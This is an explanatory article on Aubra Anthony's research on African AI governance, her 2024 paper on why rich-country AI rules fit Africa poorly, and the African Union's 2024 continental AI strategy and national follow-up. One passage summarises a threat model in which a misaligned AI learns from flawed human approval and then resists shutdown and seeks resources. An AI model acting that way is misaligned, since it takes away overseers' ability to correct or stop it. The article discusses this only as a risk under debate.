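# Aubra Anthony on African AI governance and the African Union AI strategy

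## Aubra Anthony's career and African AI policy before mid-2024

Aubra Anthony is a technology policy researcher who worked at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. She argues that artificial intelligence rules written in rich countries suit Africa poorly, and that African states gain leverage by acting together. She published most of this argument in 2024 and 2025, when the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, endorsed a continental AI plan and governments began to respond to it.

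### From physics to aid policy

Anthony trained as a physicist. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Aubra Anthony* page, she took her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, working on a neutrino experiment whose results earned a Nobel Prize, and then coordinated data analysis for a cosmology collaboration. In the Carnegie Endowment's *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022), a first-person note from the summer she joined, she recalled that her scientific training had taught her to see technology as a neutral tool for reaching answers that are objectively right or wrong. Working in international development persuaded her instead that designers build their own assumptions and values into technology.

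Her example comes from Ashesi University in Ghana, where USAID had sent her to help with a workshop on machine learning. In machine learning, computers learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Computer science students were exploring what trust and fairness in such systems mean in Ghana. One speaker described a model that judged whether drivers were insurable. Its makers had tuned it on driving patterns in American suburbs, and it failed miserably in West Africa. Everyone in the room found this funny, but Anthony was troubled that consequential decisions around the world relied on systems designed with only the United States in mind.

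This is a single secondhand anecdote, without the application's name or a failure rate. But it follows the same pattern as many of the cases she has used since, in which a model works where its makers built it and goes wrong where people drive or farm differently. In the same note, she wrote of the technology's "tremendous potential" for growth and open government, and she did not conclude that poorer countries should do without it. She weighed that potential against the risk of "adverse digital incorporation", in which a digital system includes people on terms that leave them worse off.

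At USAID she turned this concern into guidance for aid workers and then into agency policy. *Reflecting the past, shaping the future* (Anthony, Paul and Jolley, 2018) is a 98-page guide for donors and their partners with little technical experience. It explains common machine-learning techniques, the problems they suit, and how they can fail in developing countries. Anthony and her co-authors also ask aid agencies to acknowledge their own part in making those failures more or less likely.

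USAID's first Digital Strategy followed in 2020. Carnegie's biography credits Anthony with leading its development, with contributions from more than 100 colleagues in the agency's Washington offices and 25 of its missions abroad. GovCIO Media's *USAID First Digital Development Chief Talks Tech Strategy* credits Christopher Burns, then the agency's chief digital development officer, with spearheading it. Both can be right if Burns championed the strategy and Anthony managed the writing, though neither account describes their roles that way. Digital Watch's *USAID unveils Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for its development work* summarises the strategy's two aims as using digital technology responsibly in aid programmes and helping countries build digital ecosystems that are inclusive, open and secure.

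Anthony kept using the word "ecosystem". An AI ecosystem is what a country needs to build and use AI: data, electricity, connectivity, skills, institutions, money and compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The term shifts attention away from the model itself. A government can download a capable model for free and still get little from it if the power fails or nobody has digitised the records the model needs.

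Anthony led the work of turning the earlier research into USAID's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which Samantha Power, the head of USAID, launched in May 2022. The plan applied the Digital Strategy's two aims to AI and added a third. *USAID unveils action plan for responsible artificial intelligence*, on the German development ministry's digital policy site, BMZ Digital.Global, describes the third aim as a larger role for USAID in global AI policy, including work to give developing countries a voice there. Anthony's later case for Africa grows out of the plan's second and third aims.

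The plan came from a US government agency, however, and American interests shaped the work around it. A USAID employee and a former contractor told Bloomberg Law that much of the agency's AI effort went into showing poorer countries a credible and more benign alternative to Chinese technology (*AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down*, 2025). The same project can help a country build its own AI and limit China's influence there, unless the government also wants independence from American suppliers.

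Anthony joined Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program in 2022 and became one of the leaders of its work on AI outside rich countries. She was still a senior fellow in March 2025. By June she was a nonresident scholar, a looser affiliation that she still held in mid-August. Carnegie now lists her as a former nonresident scholar but doesn't give the date she left. Her World Bank contributor page, *Aubra Anthony*, gives her newer post as teaching assistant professor in the University of Tennessee's College of Emerging and Collaborative Studies.

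### Her writing and remarks on Africa

The record is short, and she shares nearly all of it with co-authors.

- April 2024, a long paper. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explain why international AI rules fail many of the people they are supposed to protect. Lakshmee Sharma and Elina Noor were fellow Carnegie scholars. The paper deals with poorer countries in general and draws several of its main cases from Africa. It opened a Carnegie series, and Anthony and Noor moderated a discussion on the same theme that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) held on 9 May.
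- Autumn 2024 or later, a blog post. World Bank's *From the margins to the center* has three authors: Anthony, Jane Munga of Carnegie's Africa Program, and Sharmista Appaya, who leads the bank's work on digital data infrastructure. It reports on a roundtable about African AI governance held beside a United Nations summit in New York in September 2024.
- 19 March 2025, remarks to the press. Anthony spoke to Bloomberg Law about the closure of USAID and its effect on AI work abroad.
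- 24 June 2025, spoken remarks. She joined a panel by video at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, which took place that year in Norway. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #53 AI for Sustainable Development Country Insights and Strategies* (2025) contains a summary and transcript.
- 14 August 2025, a blog post for the United Nations Development Programme. Anthony, Adepoju and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Sustainable Development*, sum up that panel. There are six authors, Sharma among them.

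The August 2025 post appears to be her latest publication on the subject. These publications differ considerably as evidence of Anthony's own views. The April 2024 paper is a sustained argument on which she is the first-listed author. The World Bank post mostly reports what ministers, executives and academics said at the roundtable, often in unattributed quotations, and a reader cannot tell which of the three authors contributed what.

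Some terms from the 2024 paper recur in everything after it. Anthony and her co-authors use "Global North" and "Global South" for richer and poorer states and their institutions. They use "Global Majority" for the people and communities, wherever they live, who make up the larger part of humanity and whom others have exploited, racialised or marginalised. For example, a Kenyan ministry is part of the Global South, and a poor Black neighbourhood in an American city is part of the Global Majority.

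Carnegie has also published research on African AI policy in which Anthony had no part. *Understanding Africa’s AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) counted and compared the continent's AI strategies; Sylvester Quansah is a research analyst in the Africa Program. Munga's most recent piece on the subject, *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026), is about a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026. Lakshmee Sharma, another Carnegie author, co-wrote two of the pieces listed above. Because topics and co-authors overlap, it is easy to mistakenly credit Anthony with the Africa Program's findings, such as Munga and Quansah's count of national strategies.

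### How the African Union makes policy

The AU acts through its member governments. Staff at the Commission, its permanent secretariat in Addis Ababa, draft policies, consult experts and governments, and follow up on members' decisions. A specialised committee of the national ministers responsible for the subject, in this case communications and digital technology, then examines a draft. The draft next goes to the Executive Council, made up of the members' foreign ministers or other ministers sent in their place. The Council decides on policies of common interest and answers to the Assembly of heads of state and government.

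An endorsement by the Executive Council shows that African governments agree on a direction, but it does not change the law in any of their countries. The European Union can pass a regulation, such as its AI Act, that applies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine companies that break it. An AU continental strategy is not binding in this way, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. It gains force only when a member state writes it into a national plan or a law and funds the result. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, calls this "domestication" and treats it as the first step towards putting the AU's plan into practice.

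The AU can make binding rules by treaty, but treaties are slow and bind only the states that ratify them. AU leaders adopted the Malabo Convention, which covers cyber security and personal data protection, in 2014, but it did not get the fifteen ratifications it needed until 2023. Nine years is a long time in AI, and the kind of language model that now dominates the field did not exist in 2014. A strategy avoids that wait, but governments are free to ignore it.

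Strategies of this sort are soft law, meaning documents such as policies and standards that guide conduct without legal force. Munga and Quansah take the term from a World Bank report that sorts AI governance into four approaches: soft law, self-governance by industry, hard law on the European model, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try out a product under supervision. They find that Africa's AI-specific rules are overwhelmingly soft law.

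### National strategies at the start of 2024

CIPIT names five African states that had national AI strategies before the AU had its own. Mauritius published the first in 2018. Egypt followed in 2021, then Benin, Rwanda and Senegal in 2023. The list may miss one or two. By September 2025 Munga and Quansah counted fifteen national documents, of which five dated from 2024 and at least three from 2025. That leaves seven at most from earlier years, so on their count at least 48 of the AU's 55 members entered 2024 without an AI strategy. CIPIT says Kenya, South Africa and Uganda were drafting strategies or had written AI into broader technology policies.

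Munga and Quansah point out that data protection and cybersecurity laws also govern AI, so countries without an AI strategy still had rules for it. Unlike the strategies, these laws are binding. A company that fed Kenyan medical records into a model in 2023, for example, had to comply with Kenya's Data Protection Act regardless of the state of Kenya's AI policy. A dedicated strategy adds coordination by setting out for ministries which uses of AI the government wants to encourage and what the country must build first.

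That can involve a lot of groundwork. Before Rwanda wrote an AI policy, it ran a "data revolution" strategy from 2017 to 2022 that strengthened the national statistics institute, improved the organization of public records and made it easier for government agencies to share data. CIPIT notes that Rwanda's AI policy kept the same focus on the quality and quantity of data. Senegal's strategy emphasized AI that works in local languages. Rwanda's document is formally a policy, while the others are strategies. In principle, a strategy is a road map and a policy sets out more specific principles, but Munga and Quansah found that African governments use the two in much the same way. Across all fifteen documents, the most common priority sectors are agriculture, health and government services, and every government says it needs to develop skills and governance.

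Hardware was the harder problem. According to Munga and Quansah, Africa had less than 1 percent of the world's data centres in 2024. The supercomputers best suited to AI work were in two countries, Morocco and South Africa. Even a well-written national strategy could do little about this on its own, since few African governments can afford a large computing centre and the power supply it needs.

### Why the African Union began its own strategy

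CIPIT gives several reasons for the AU's decision. Use of AI on the continent was growing, and other regions were passing laws, such as the EU's AI Act, that reflected their own priorities. Most African governments had no AI strategy, and the existing ones had been developed separately. The AU wanted a harmonised approach that started from African values and experience.

Harmonisation also has practical uses. Munga and Quansah describe a meeting in Kigali in April 2025 where African ministers and officials said aligned policies would spare countries duplicated work, support the continent's free trade area and give Africa a single, more influential voice abroad. The AU had already endorsed its strategy by then, so the meeting is better evidence of what governments had come to want from a common plan than of why the Commission started one. The participants also warned against "copy-pasting"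 a continental text into national policy, a concern that is hard to reconcile with very close alignment. A plan general enough to suit both Egypt and Lesotho leaves much for each country to work out itself.

The Commission had earlier texts to build on. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments based in Kigali, had published an AI blueprint for the continent in 2021. That year the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's human rights body, also passed Resolution 473, which called for a study of what AI and robotics mean for rights in Africa. The AU's Data Policy Framework followed in 2022, and the Malabo Convention finally took effect in 2023. Together these texts covered rights and data reasonably well but offered governments much less on compute, investment and skills.

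Anthony, Sharma and Noor published their paper on 30 April 2024, when the Commission's draft of the Continental AI Strategy had not yet reached the ministers responsible for communications. The ministers approved the draft in June, and the Executive Council endorsed the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

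## April 2024: why AI rules made in rich countries fit Africa badly

By 2024 many international statements on AI shared the principles that systems should be trustworthy, human-centred, open and explainable. Anthony and colleagues do not reject these principles, but they argue that the people who wrote them took for granted conditions common in North America and Europe, such as digitised records, steady electricity and a company office that can deal with a complaint. They cite a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance, 58 percent of which came from those two continents. They trace the resulting harm to three contrasts: between consumers and producers of AI, between technical and sociotechnical views of it, and between principle and practice.

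### Consumers and producers

A few companies, most of them American, build the leading models, and people in the Global South mainly use what those companies supply. Anthony and colleagues argue that the harm starts with decisions that look technical. Someone building a tool to detect tuberculosis must decide whether it is worse to alarm a healthy patient or to miss a sick one. A city hospital and a rural clinic might decide differently, but the developer usually makes one choice for everyone.

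In their Tanzanian case, the government faced such a choice and avoided it. More than 95 percent of the country's roadways, they report, are partially paved dirt roads. The government wanted AI to help it allocate its road maintenance budget, but existing algorithms, trained on smooth American and European roads, did not work well enough. So it worked with research scientists, who labelled Tanzanian road data by hand and trained a new algorithm on it from scratch. For a narrow task, then, a country can be more than a consumer of AI if somebody pays for the local data.

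The labels can be wrong too. *Machine Learning for Classifying Road Conditions in Tanzania* describes a similar pilot, in which the team had to replace its first five-point scale of road quality because the scale, adapted from richer countries, was unsuitable. The pilot missed some of its objectives and was hard to expand because it needed expert quality control.

Distance also makes errors hard to correct. Multinationals tend to keep their responsible-AI staff at headquarters and use regional offices for sales and operations, so a Kenyan user who complains reaches someone with no power over the model. Governments hesitate to press the companies on this because they also want their investment. In early 2024, six American technology companies each had a market value above the annual output of any African country. The comparison is loose, because market value is a stock of wealth and output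 is a flow, but it gives some idea of the imbalance in bargaining power.

### Technical and sociotechnical views

Anthony and colleagues think AI is always sociotechnical, meaning that its behaviour depends on the society that builds and uses it as well as on its engineering. They think harm follows when developers and regulators assume a model will work the same way everywhere. The problem often starts with inaccurate or incomplete data. In some communities, people think it unlucky to count their children, so household surveys record the wrong number. Financial records list formal assets but omit informal ones.

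Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, who spent twenty months in African countries studying how people use AI, found an example of the last problem in credit scoring. None of the credit-scoring tools described in *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) could take account of a *chama*, an informal East African savings group whose members pay in regularly and lend to one another. A member with a long record of reliable payments may therefore look like someone with no record.

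Anthony and colleagues' best numbers for this kind of harm come from India, where an algorithm meant to detect welfare fraud removed 1.9 million claimants from the rolls. Officials rechecked about 200,000 of them and found that at least 15,000, roughly 7 percent, had been wrongly excluded. Frontline staff had trusted the software over the documents people brought to prove their case. A better model would have wrongly excluded fewer people, but those staff would still have turned them away.

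### Principle and practice

Explainability means that people can find out why a system gave a particular answer. Anthony and colleagues say that rules usually define it from the point of view of the developer, who can inspect the model, and that the person affected by the answer often gets no explanation. Their main example comes from Effoduh.

Dairy farmers in Kiambu County, Kenya, photographed their cows and, with help from technical operators, uploaded the pictures to a platform that looked for disease and suggested treatment. The platform often marked Boran and Sahiwal cows as undernourished. These breeds are naturally lean because they walk long distances to graze and need less feed. The platform's ideal weights resembled those of Holstein, Angus or Hereford cattle, which are bred for milk or beef. The farmers had no way to question this standard or to tell the developers which breeds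 they kept.

Anthony and colleagues state as fact that the American-designed tool judged Kenyan cattle by American weights. Effoduh is more careful, writing that unrepresentative data "may be partly responsible" and that the herders could not confirm it. Some of the treatment advice may have been sound. Because of this doubt, I think the example illustrates the need for explanation better than it illustrates inaccuracy. A herder who cannot tell whether a cow is underfed or the tool is using the wrong standard has no good reason either to follow the advice or to ignore it.

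Effoduh's remedy is partly to have people explain AI results. In Tanzania, midwives and health workers at a women's organisation asked the developers of an AI ultrasound tool for training, then explained its results to patients in Swahili. Developers may not build explanations into their tools even when they know how. For *Practitioner Perspectives on Model Explainability in AI for Social Good*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 people who build AI tools, mainly for projects in the Global South. Most knew about techniques for explaining models, but many did not use them.

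Openness has a similar gap, because free access to a text does not include the right to build something with it. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, wanted to train language tools on Biblical texts that exist in more than 300 languages, many of which have little other digital text. Anybody could read the translations online, but the Jehovah's Witnesses, based in the United States, held the copyright and refused permission. Researchers who ask for permission can therefore end up with less data than those who copy without asking.

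The three African cases are illustrations and can't show how often imported AI fails in Africa. Anthony and colleagues give no error rate for the road or cattle tools and don't estimate how much the refusal harmed Masakhane. They also mention successes, including image-recognition tools for crop pests that reportedly saved Tanzanian smallholders $100 million.

### Openness and a community's control of its data

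Anthony and colleagues like openness because it lowers the cost of entry. A small firm in Accra can adapt an existing open model and avoid being locked in to a supplier it cannot leave without losing its data or rebuilding its systems. Open models have already helped developers in India and Southeast Asia serve languages that the large companies had neglected.

The same openness can tie those developers more closely to the large companies. The makers of SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, started from Meta's Llama 2, which Meta advertised as open source despite restrictions in its licence. TensorFlow, Google's free toolkit for building models, works well with the specialised chips in Google's paid cloud service. A developer who pays nothing for the software can still depend on an American company for the base model, the tools and the compute.

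Communities face a different problem when the open resource is their own language or knowledge. Recording a mainly oral language takes equipment, transcribers and interpreters, and technologists often expect the result to be free for the public to use. A company can then use it in a product and keep the profit. This is data extraction, in which most of the value of a community's data goes elsewhere. Anthony and colleagues quote the African scholars Chijioke Okorie and Vukosi Marivate on Igbo and Setswana sayings about people who recommend sharing property that isn't theirs. Angela Oduor Lungati of Ushahidi, which makes tools for collecting reports from the public, raises the same issue in the University of Oxford's *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, asking who decides how people's data will shape decisions about them.

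Anthony and colleagues want copyright exceptions that let researchers mine text and data, which would have helped Masakhane. They also praise Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that uses a protective licence to control its language data. These aims conflict, because an exception broad enough to cover the Bible translations could also let an outside laboratory mine Māori recordings. Limiting the exception to research helps only a little, since research models often become products. They recognise the tension and suggest agreements on consent, opt-outs and licensing, but do not say whose claim should take priority when a community refuses and researchers have a good use for the data.

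### What they ask governments and companies to do

Most of the recommendations are for institutions in the Global North. Anthony and colleagues ask the US government to put safeguards on exported AI, to consider using trade arrangements or export controls to do so, and to press American companies to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights. They also suggest that US agencies help other countries' regulators report and sort AI incidents. They want standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its European counterparts, to incorporate the experience of the Global Majority and train newcomers in how standards work. They want companies to connect their regional offices to their central responsible-AI teams, and to have research centres like Google's in Accra and Microsoft's in Nairobi work on local problems.

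Under the American part of this plan, the US government would bring its conduct abroad into line with its policy at home, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That part lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than nine months after the paper came out. The proposals for companies and standards bodies did not depend on the order, but they lost a potential backer in the US government.

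So more depends on what Global South states can do together. Anthony and colleagues recommend collective bargaining, in which countries negotiate jointly with technology companies or powerful governments. Tax is their clearest example. A country that acts alone in taxing large technology companies risks angering the United States while it is trying to attract investment, and a group would be harder to single out.

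They end by asking the AU, which was still drafting its strategy, to prioritize guidance on how the continent can gain power through collective action, both to develop AI ecosystems and to attract investment that benefits Africans. They also want governments to tie AI to the African Continental Free Trade Area, the treaty that lowers trade barriers between African states, so that foreign companies would take the larger market seriously.

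### How much leverage small markets have

Anthony and colleagues offer India as evidence that companies will accept a Global South country's terms. Indian law can make platforms liable for harmful content that users post, and companies accept this to stay in the market. But India has more than a billion people under one national government. Africa has a similar population divided among 55 AU members, and a company can leave most of those markets individually without losing much.

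A government also can't easily withhold its market. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, point out that people can get round a national block with a virtual private network, and that the data centres running a model may be abroad. African states have more to bargain with when a company needs a public contract, a licence, access to official records, or land and power for a data centre. Speakers at a February 2026 panel therefore wanted governments to write safety benchmarks and audits into their purchasing rules, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

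Holding a coalition together may be harder than forming one, because a data centre can be built in only one country. In May 2024 Microsoft and the technology company G42 announced a $1 billion programme for Kenya. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the foreign investments that could create dependence. A Kenyan government would need a strong reason to turn down such an offer so that the whole continent could ask for better terms. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, told the February panel that African countries should stop competing.

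The trade area could help, since it rests on a treaty with obligations and a procedure for disputes, whereas an AU strategy is not binding. However, a free trade area mainly governs trade among its members and does not give them a common trade policy towards outsiders, like the European Union's. To bargain jointly with Microsoft or the US government, African states would need a further agreement, probably including a share of the compute or revenue for countries that did not get the data centre. Anthony and colleagues say collective action depends on the strength of existing ties, but they do not work out such an agreement.

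### Whether advanced AI is an African priority

AI safety in the Global North usually focuses on failures of AI systems. In the April 2024 paper's most disputed claim, Anthony and colleagues write that the key AI risks in the Global South "today" often have less to do with such failures than with extraction, exclusion and marginalisation. One of their examples is the contract workers in Kenya and elsewhere who review hundreds of items a day, some showing murder or child abuse, and often get little counselling.

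Abungu and colleagues answer that Global South governments need to worry about highly capable AI in particular, by which they mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level. They expect the harm to fall disproportionately on these countries, for reasons that include:

- Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour, on which many poorer countries have built their exports.
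- Armed groups could obtain more autonomous weapons, and governments could watch and silence critics at lower cost where courts and regulators are weak.
- Persuasive systems could manipulate people more easily, and models with Western values built in could crowd out other cultures.
- Misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend, could cause mass death or even human extinction.

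According to the misalignment argument, developers cannot fully specify what they want, so they reward behaviour that looks right to human evaluators. Evaluators sometimes approve the wrong thing, and the system learns from that approval. A capable system with a bad goal then has reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal.

Most of this list is compatible with what Anthony and colleagues wrote. Lost wages, surveillance and cultural pressure are forms of exclusion and marginalisation, and stronger technology makes them worse. Both groups also recommend coalitions. They disagree about misalignment, and about whether a government with few AI experts should have them work on systems that do not exist yet.

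They also rely on different surveys of trust in AI. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which distrust was highest in lower-income countries, and fear that distrust will hold back useful tools. Abungu and colleagues cite later surveys that found higher trust in developing countries, including South Africa, and fear that trusting users will be easy to manipulate. The surveys covered different countries, so the findings may both be right. Neither should be treated as strong evidence where people barely know the technology. In a survey of 3,095 South Africans, reported in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), about two-thirds had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means.

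Thigo takes a position close to Anthony's. At the February 2026 panel he put dependence, data extraction and threats to democracy first, and dismissed the idea of an AI starting a nuclear war: "the chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa, come on". He still wanted a few scientists to study rogue models. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town called that research extremely important, but in the short term he was more worried about election disinformation campaigns, which one person can now run with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself.

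African safety research has mostly followed this order of priorities. Segun, Abungu and 23 colleagues cover election deepfakes, cybercrime, job losses and electronic waste. Under "loss of control" they write mainly about armed groups hijacking military AI, and hardly at all about a system that escapes its operators. They found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, though their data stop in November 2023. They propose an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly AU forum whose tasks would include negotiating collectively with technology companies.

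Some of this has begun. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance now run an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with Canadian and British funding. In February 2026 fifteen organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans to develop multilingual tests, purchasing guidelines and checks on health tools. At the launch, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why language matters for safety. The local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", and a model that misses the meaning could miss an emergency.

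Abungu and colleagues thought highly capable AI was five to ten years away. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect. A bank in Nairobi can use such an agent now, and if the agent has access to customers' accounts, it can do damage without any control over nuclear weapons. The claim that extraction and exclusion matter more reasonably described the harms recorded by April 2024, but it is a poor guide to what African governments should prepare for now.

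Anthony's first contrast helps explain why. A country that only consumes AI has little chance to inspect a model for faults, whether a bad cattle template or an agent that ignores instructions, before its banks and ministries depend on it. The same African testing institute could look for both faults, but it would need access to the companies' models and enough compute to test them.

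## July 2024 onward: the African Union strategy and what governments did with it

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a 63-page plan for 2025 to 2030. The AU aims to use AI for economic growth and better public services, and to limit the harm AI does to African people and cultures. The AU Commission wrote the full text after ministers approved an outline in November 2023. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, gave technical support, and the Commission held online consultations in April 2024.

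### What the African Union asks for

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: the benefits of AI, its risks, capabilities (such as electricity, data and compute), cooperation, and investment. The main text adds governance as a sixth. Agriculture, health and education come first among the sectors where the AU wants governments to use AI.

The AU asks governments to start by enforcing their existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and competition, and amending them where AI causes new problems. It then asks them to look for gaps, for example in protection for gig workers, standards for buying AI with public money, and approval of AI medical devices. It also asks each government to write a national AI strategy after public consultation.

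Two further proposals would give ordinary people some way to object. One is an independent body in each country that oversees AI and offers redress. The other is a public register of the AI systems in use, listing the groups they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. Such a register would have given the Kenyan herders in Anthony's April 2024 paper somewhere to report a bad cattle template, though their reports would have helped only if someone read them.

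The Commission itself is to write a five-year implementation plan, fund African-led research on risks, and hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security. The AU also wants a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan to build large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. This board is probably the boldest institution in the strategy, and the AU hardly explains it. Nothing obliges American laboratories to apply, although they build many of these systems.

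### Timetable, money and enforcement

After preparations in 2024, the AU divides the work as follows:

- 2025 and 2026: set up governance bodies, help countries write national strategies, look for money and train staff.
- 2027: review progress.
- 2028 to 2030: carry out the core projects, adjusted in light of the review.

The first phase therefore ends in December 2026, and the core projects begin about three and a half years after the Accra meeting.

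The strategy has no budget. The AU says African governments and companies should provide most of the investment so that the resulting capabilities stay under African control, but it also plans to seek money from foreign governments, development institutions and companies. It proposes a financing strategy, a regional fund and two forums on finance by 2030, but gives no amount for any of them.

The AU gives itself no means of enforcing the strategy. It plans to monitor progress with an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard, both of which depend partly on what governments report about themselves.

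### Data protection and the Malabo Convention

The AU could build on two earlier texts on data. The binding one, the Malabo Convention, covers electronic transactions, cybersecurity and personal data. According to Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*, the treaty requires states that join to set up data protection authorities, criminalizes various cyber activities, and provides for cooperation in investigating them.

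The official list from the African Union (2024), dated ten days before the Accra meeting began, shows 16 ratifications. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gives 16 in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns for ratification, puts the number at 20 in 2026, which would leave 35 of the AU's 55 members that have not ratified.

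Chatham House blames the treaty's structure. Most African countries have passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, with different definitions of cybercrime and standards of evidence, but they have to accept the treaty as a single package. Another obstacle is that many people in Kenya believe Kenyan law is already more modern than the treaty, according to Naliaka (2026) in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*. Even if Kenyan law is better, it can't make another country help with an investigation. Kenya's Cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but the National Assembly had yet to do so in September 2026.

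The second text, the Data Policy Framework of 2022, advises governments but does not bind them. Under it, people should be able to see, correct, delete and transfer their data. It also recommends independent data protection authorities, but Digital Policy Alert's *The African Union adopts the Data Policy Framework* notes that each state decides whether to create one. Personal data should go abroad only to countries that protect it adequately, and Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Data Policy Framework* mentions reciprocal agreements and standard contract clauses as ways to arrange this. The framework also recommends ratifying the Malabo Convention as soon as possible, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union publishes the AU Data Policy Framework* (2022).

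The framework also distinguishes data sovereignty, which concerns who has authority over data, from data localisation, a legal duty to store or process it inside the country. The AU advises members against strict localisation, according to IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023). That advice suits a continent with few data centres, where a small country that required local storage might have nowhere suitable to put the data.

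### Sharing data and controlling it

The AI strategy applies these general rules to the needs of people who build AI. The African Union wants governments to open non-personal data to researchers and companies and to create regional data pools in areas such as climate change. Pooling matters most for small countries, whose own records may be too few to train a useful model. The AU also proposes a regional instrument on data transfers that would follow both the Malabo Convention and the Data Policy Framework.

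Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* reports that the Commission has since drafted frameworks on data sharing, cross-border flows and open data, and brought experts to Addis Ababa in December to review them. If the new frameworks take the same form as the 2022 one, governments will also be free to ignore them.

The AU recommends investing in language technology for local languages and helping to digitise material in those with little text online. It also hopes AI can help preserve languages and cultural heritage.

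The AU strategy offers much less to a community that wants to control its data. It warns that "a handful of companies" hold most of the data on Africans, and that AI systems may appropriate indigenous knowledge. But its data recommendations are mainly about collecting and sharing. They include no procedure for a community to refuse permission, charge for its recordings or claim part of the profit, as the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media tries to do with its licence. Like Anthony and her co-authors before it, the AU leaves the conflict between openness and community control unsettled.

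### How the text compares with Anthony's request

In April 2024 Anthony and colleagues had asked the AU for guidance on gaining leverage through collective action. Nothing suggests that she influenced the strategy's text. Its acknowledgements name dozens of contributors but not Anthony or her co-authors, and their paper came out on the last day of the month in which the consultations took place.

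The African Union strategy matches Anthony's recommendations most closely in diplomacy. The African Union wants a high-level mechanism, led by the Commission, to "promote collective action on AI", and workshops to agree common African positions before major international events. It also plans to use its seat in the G20, the group of large economies, where Anthony had recommended pressing shared aims. This could help states that lack the staff to follow every AI negotiation.

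The AU strategy has no similar plan for dealing with companies. It proposes to "engage with the global private sector" about assistance, data and governance, but does not mention joint negotiation or what African states should demand. It recommends standards for public purchases of AI, which could at least subject a supplier to the same audit requirement in several countries, but it does not propose that governments buy together. Shared standards are useful, though a company may find them easier to refuse than the terms of one very large order.

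Anthony and her co-authors wanted countries to negotiate jointly over the tax that big technology companies pay. They pointed to OECD decisions that limit what a country can collect from certain multinationals whose market there is worth less than 1 million euros. The AU instead wants to harmonise tax law so that African start-ups can sell more easily across borders. Both could be good policy, but the AU's proposal does not address the large foreign companies.

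Anthony had also asked governments to tie AI to the African Continental Free Trade Area. The AU describes the trade area as a market of 1.3 billion people and an opportunity for start-ups, but gives it no specific role.

Anthony's published comment on the strategy is brief and does not mention bargaining. In the World Bank post, she, Munga and Appaya wrote that the strategy encourages governments to produce national strategies, and that institutions such as the bank can support them with coordinated funding, training, technical help and policy advice.

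### National strategies after July 2024

Governments have followed that part of the plan fairly well. Munga and Quansah had counted fifteen national documents by September 2025, made up of twelve strategies and three policies. Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia published theirs in 2024, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Namibia followed in the first quarter of 2025. Ghana's cabinet approved a strategy in February 2026 and Zimbabwe launched one on 14 March, according to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*. That brings the total to sixteen or seventeen by March 2026, depending on whether the fifteen included an earlier Ghanaian text. Not all of the increase is due to the AU, because Kenya and others had started work before the Accra meeting.

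Rwanda had the least to do, since it already had an AI policy and had ratified the Malabo Convention in 2019. Just Security reports that Germany's development agency and the World Economic Forum helped develop the policy, which envisions a $589 million AI ecosystem.

Nigeria's strategy, which Carnegie lists under 2024 and Just Security dates to April 2025, promotes locally developed AI as a way to "rebalance power structures". Yet the government wrote that a Google report had guided it. That report recommends that everyone adopt cloud-first policies, which would benefit Google's cloud business. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the strategy workshop, and Google separately committed $2.1 million to support the resulting strategy. Nigeria had signed the Malabo Convention by July 2024 but had not ratified it.

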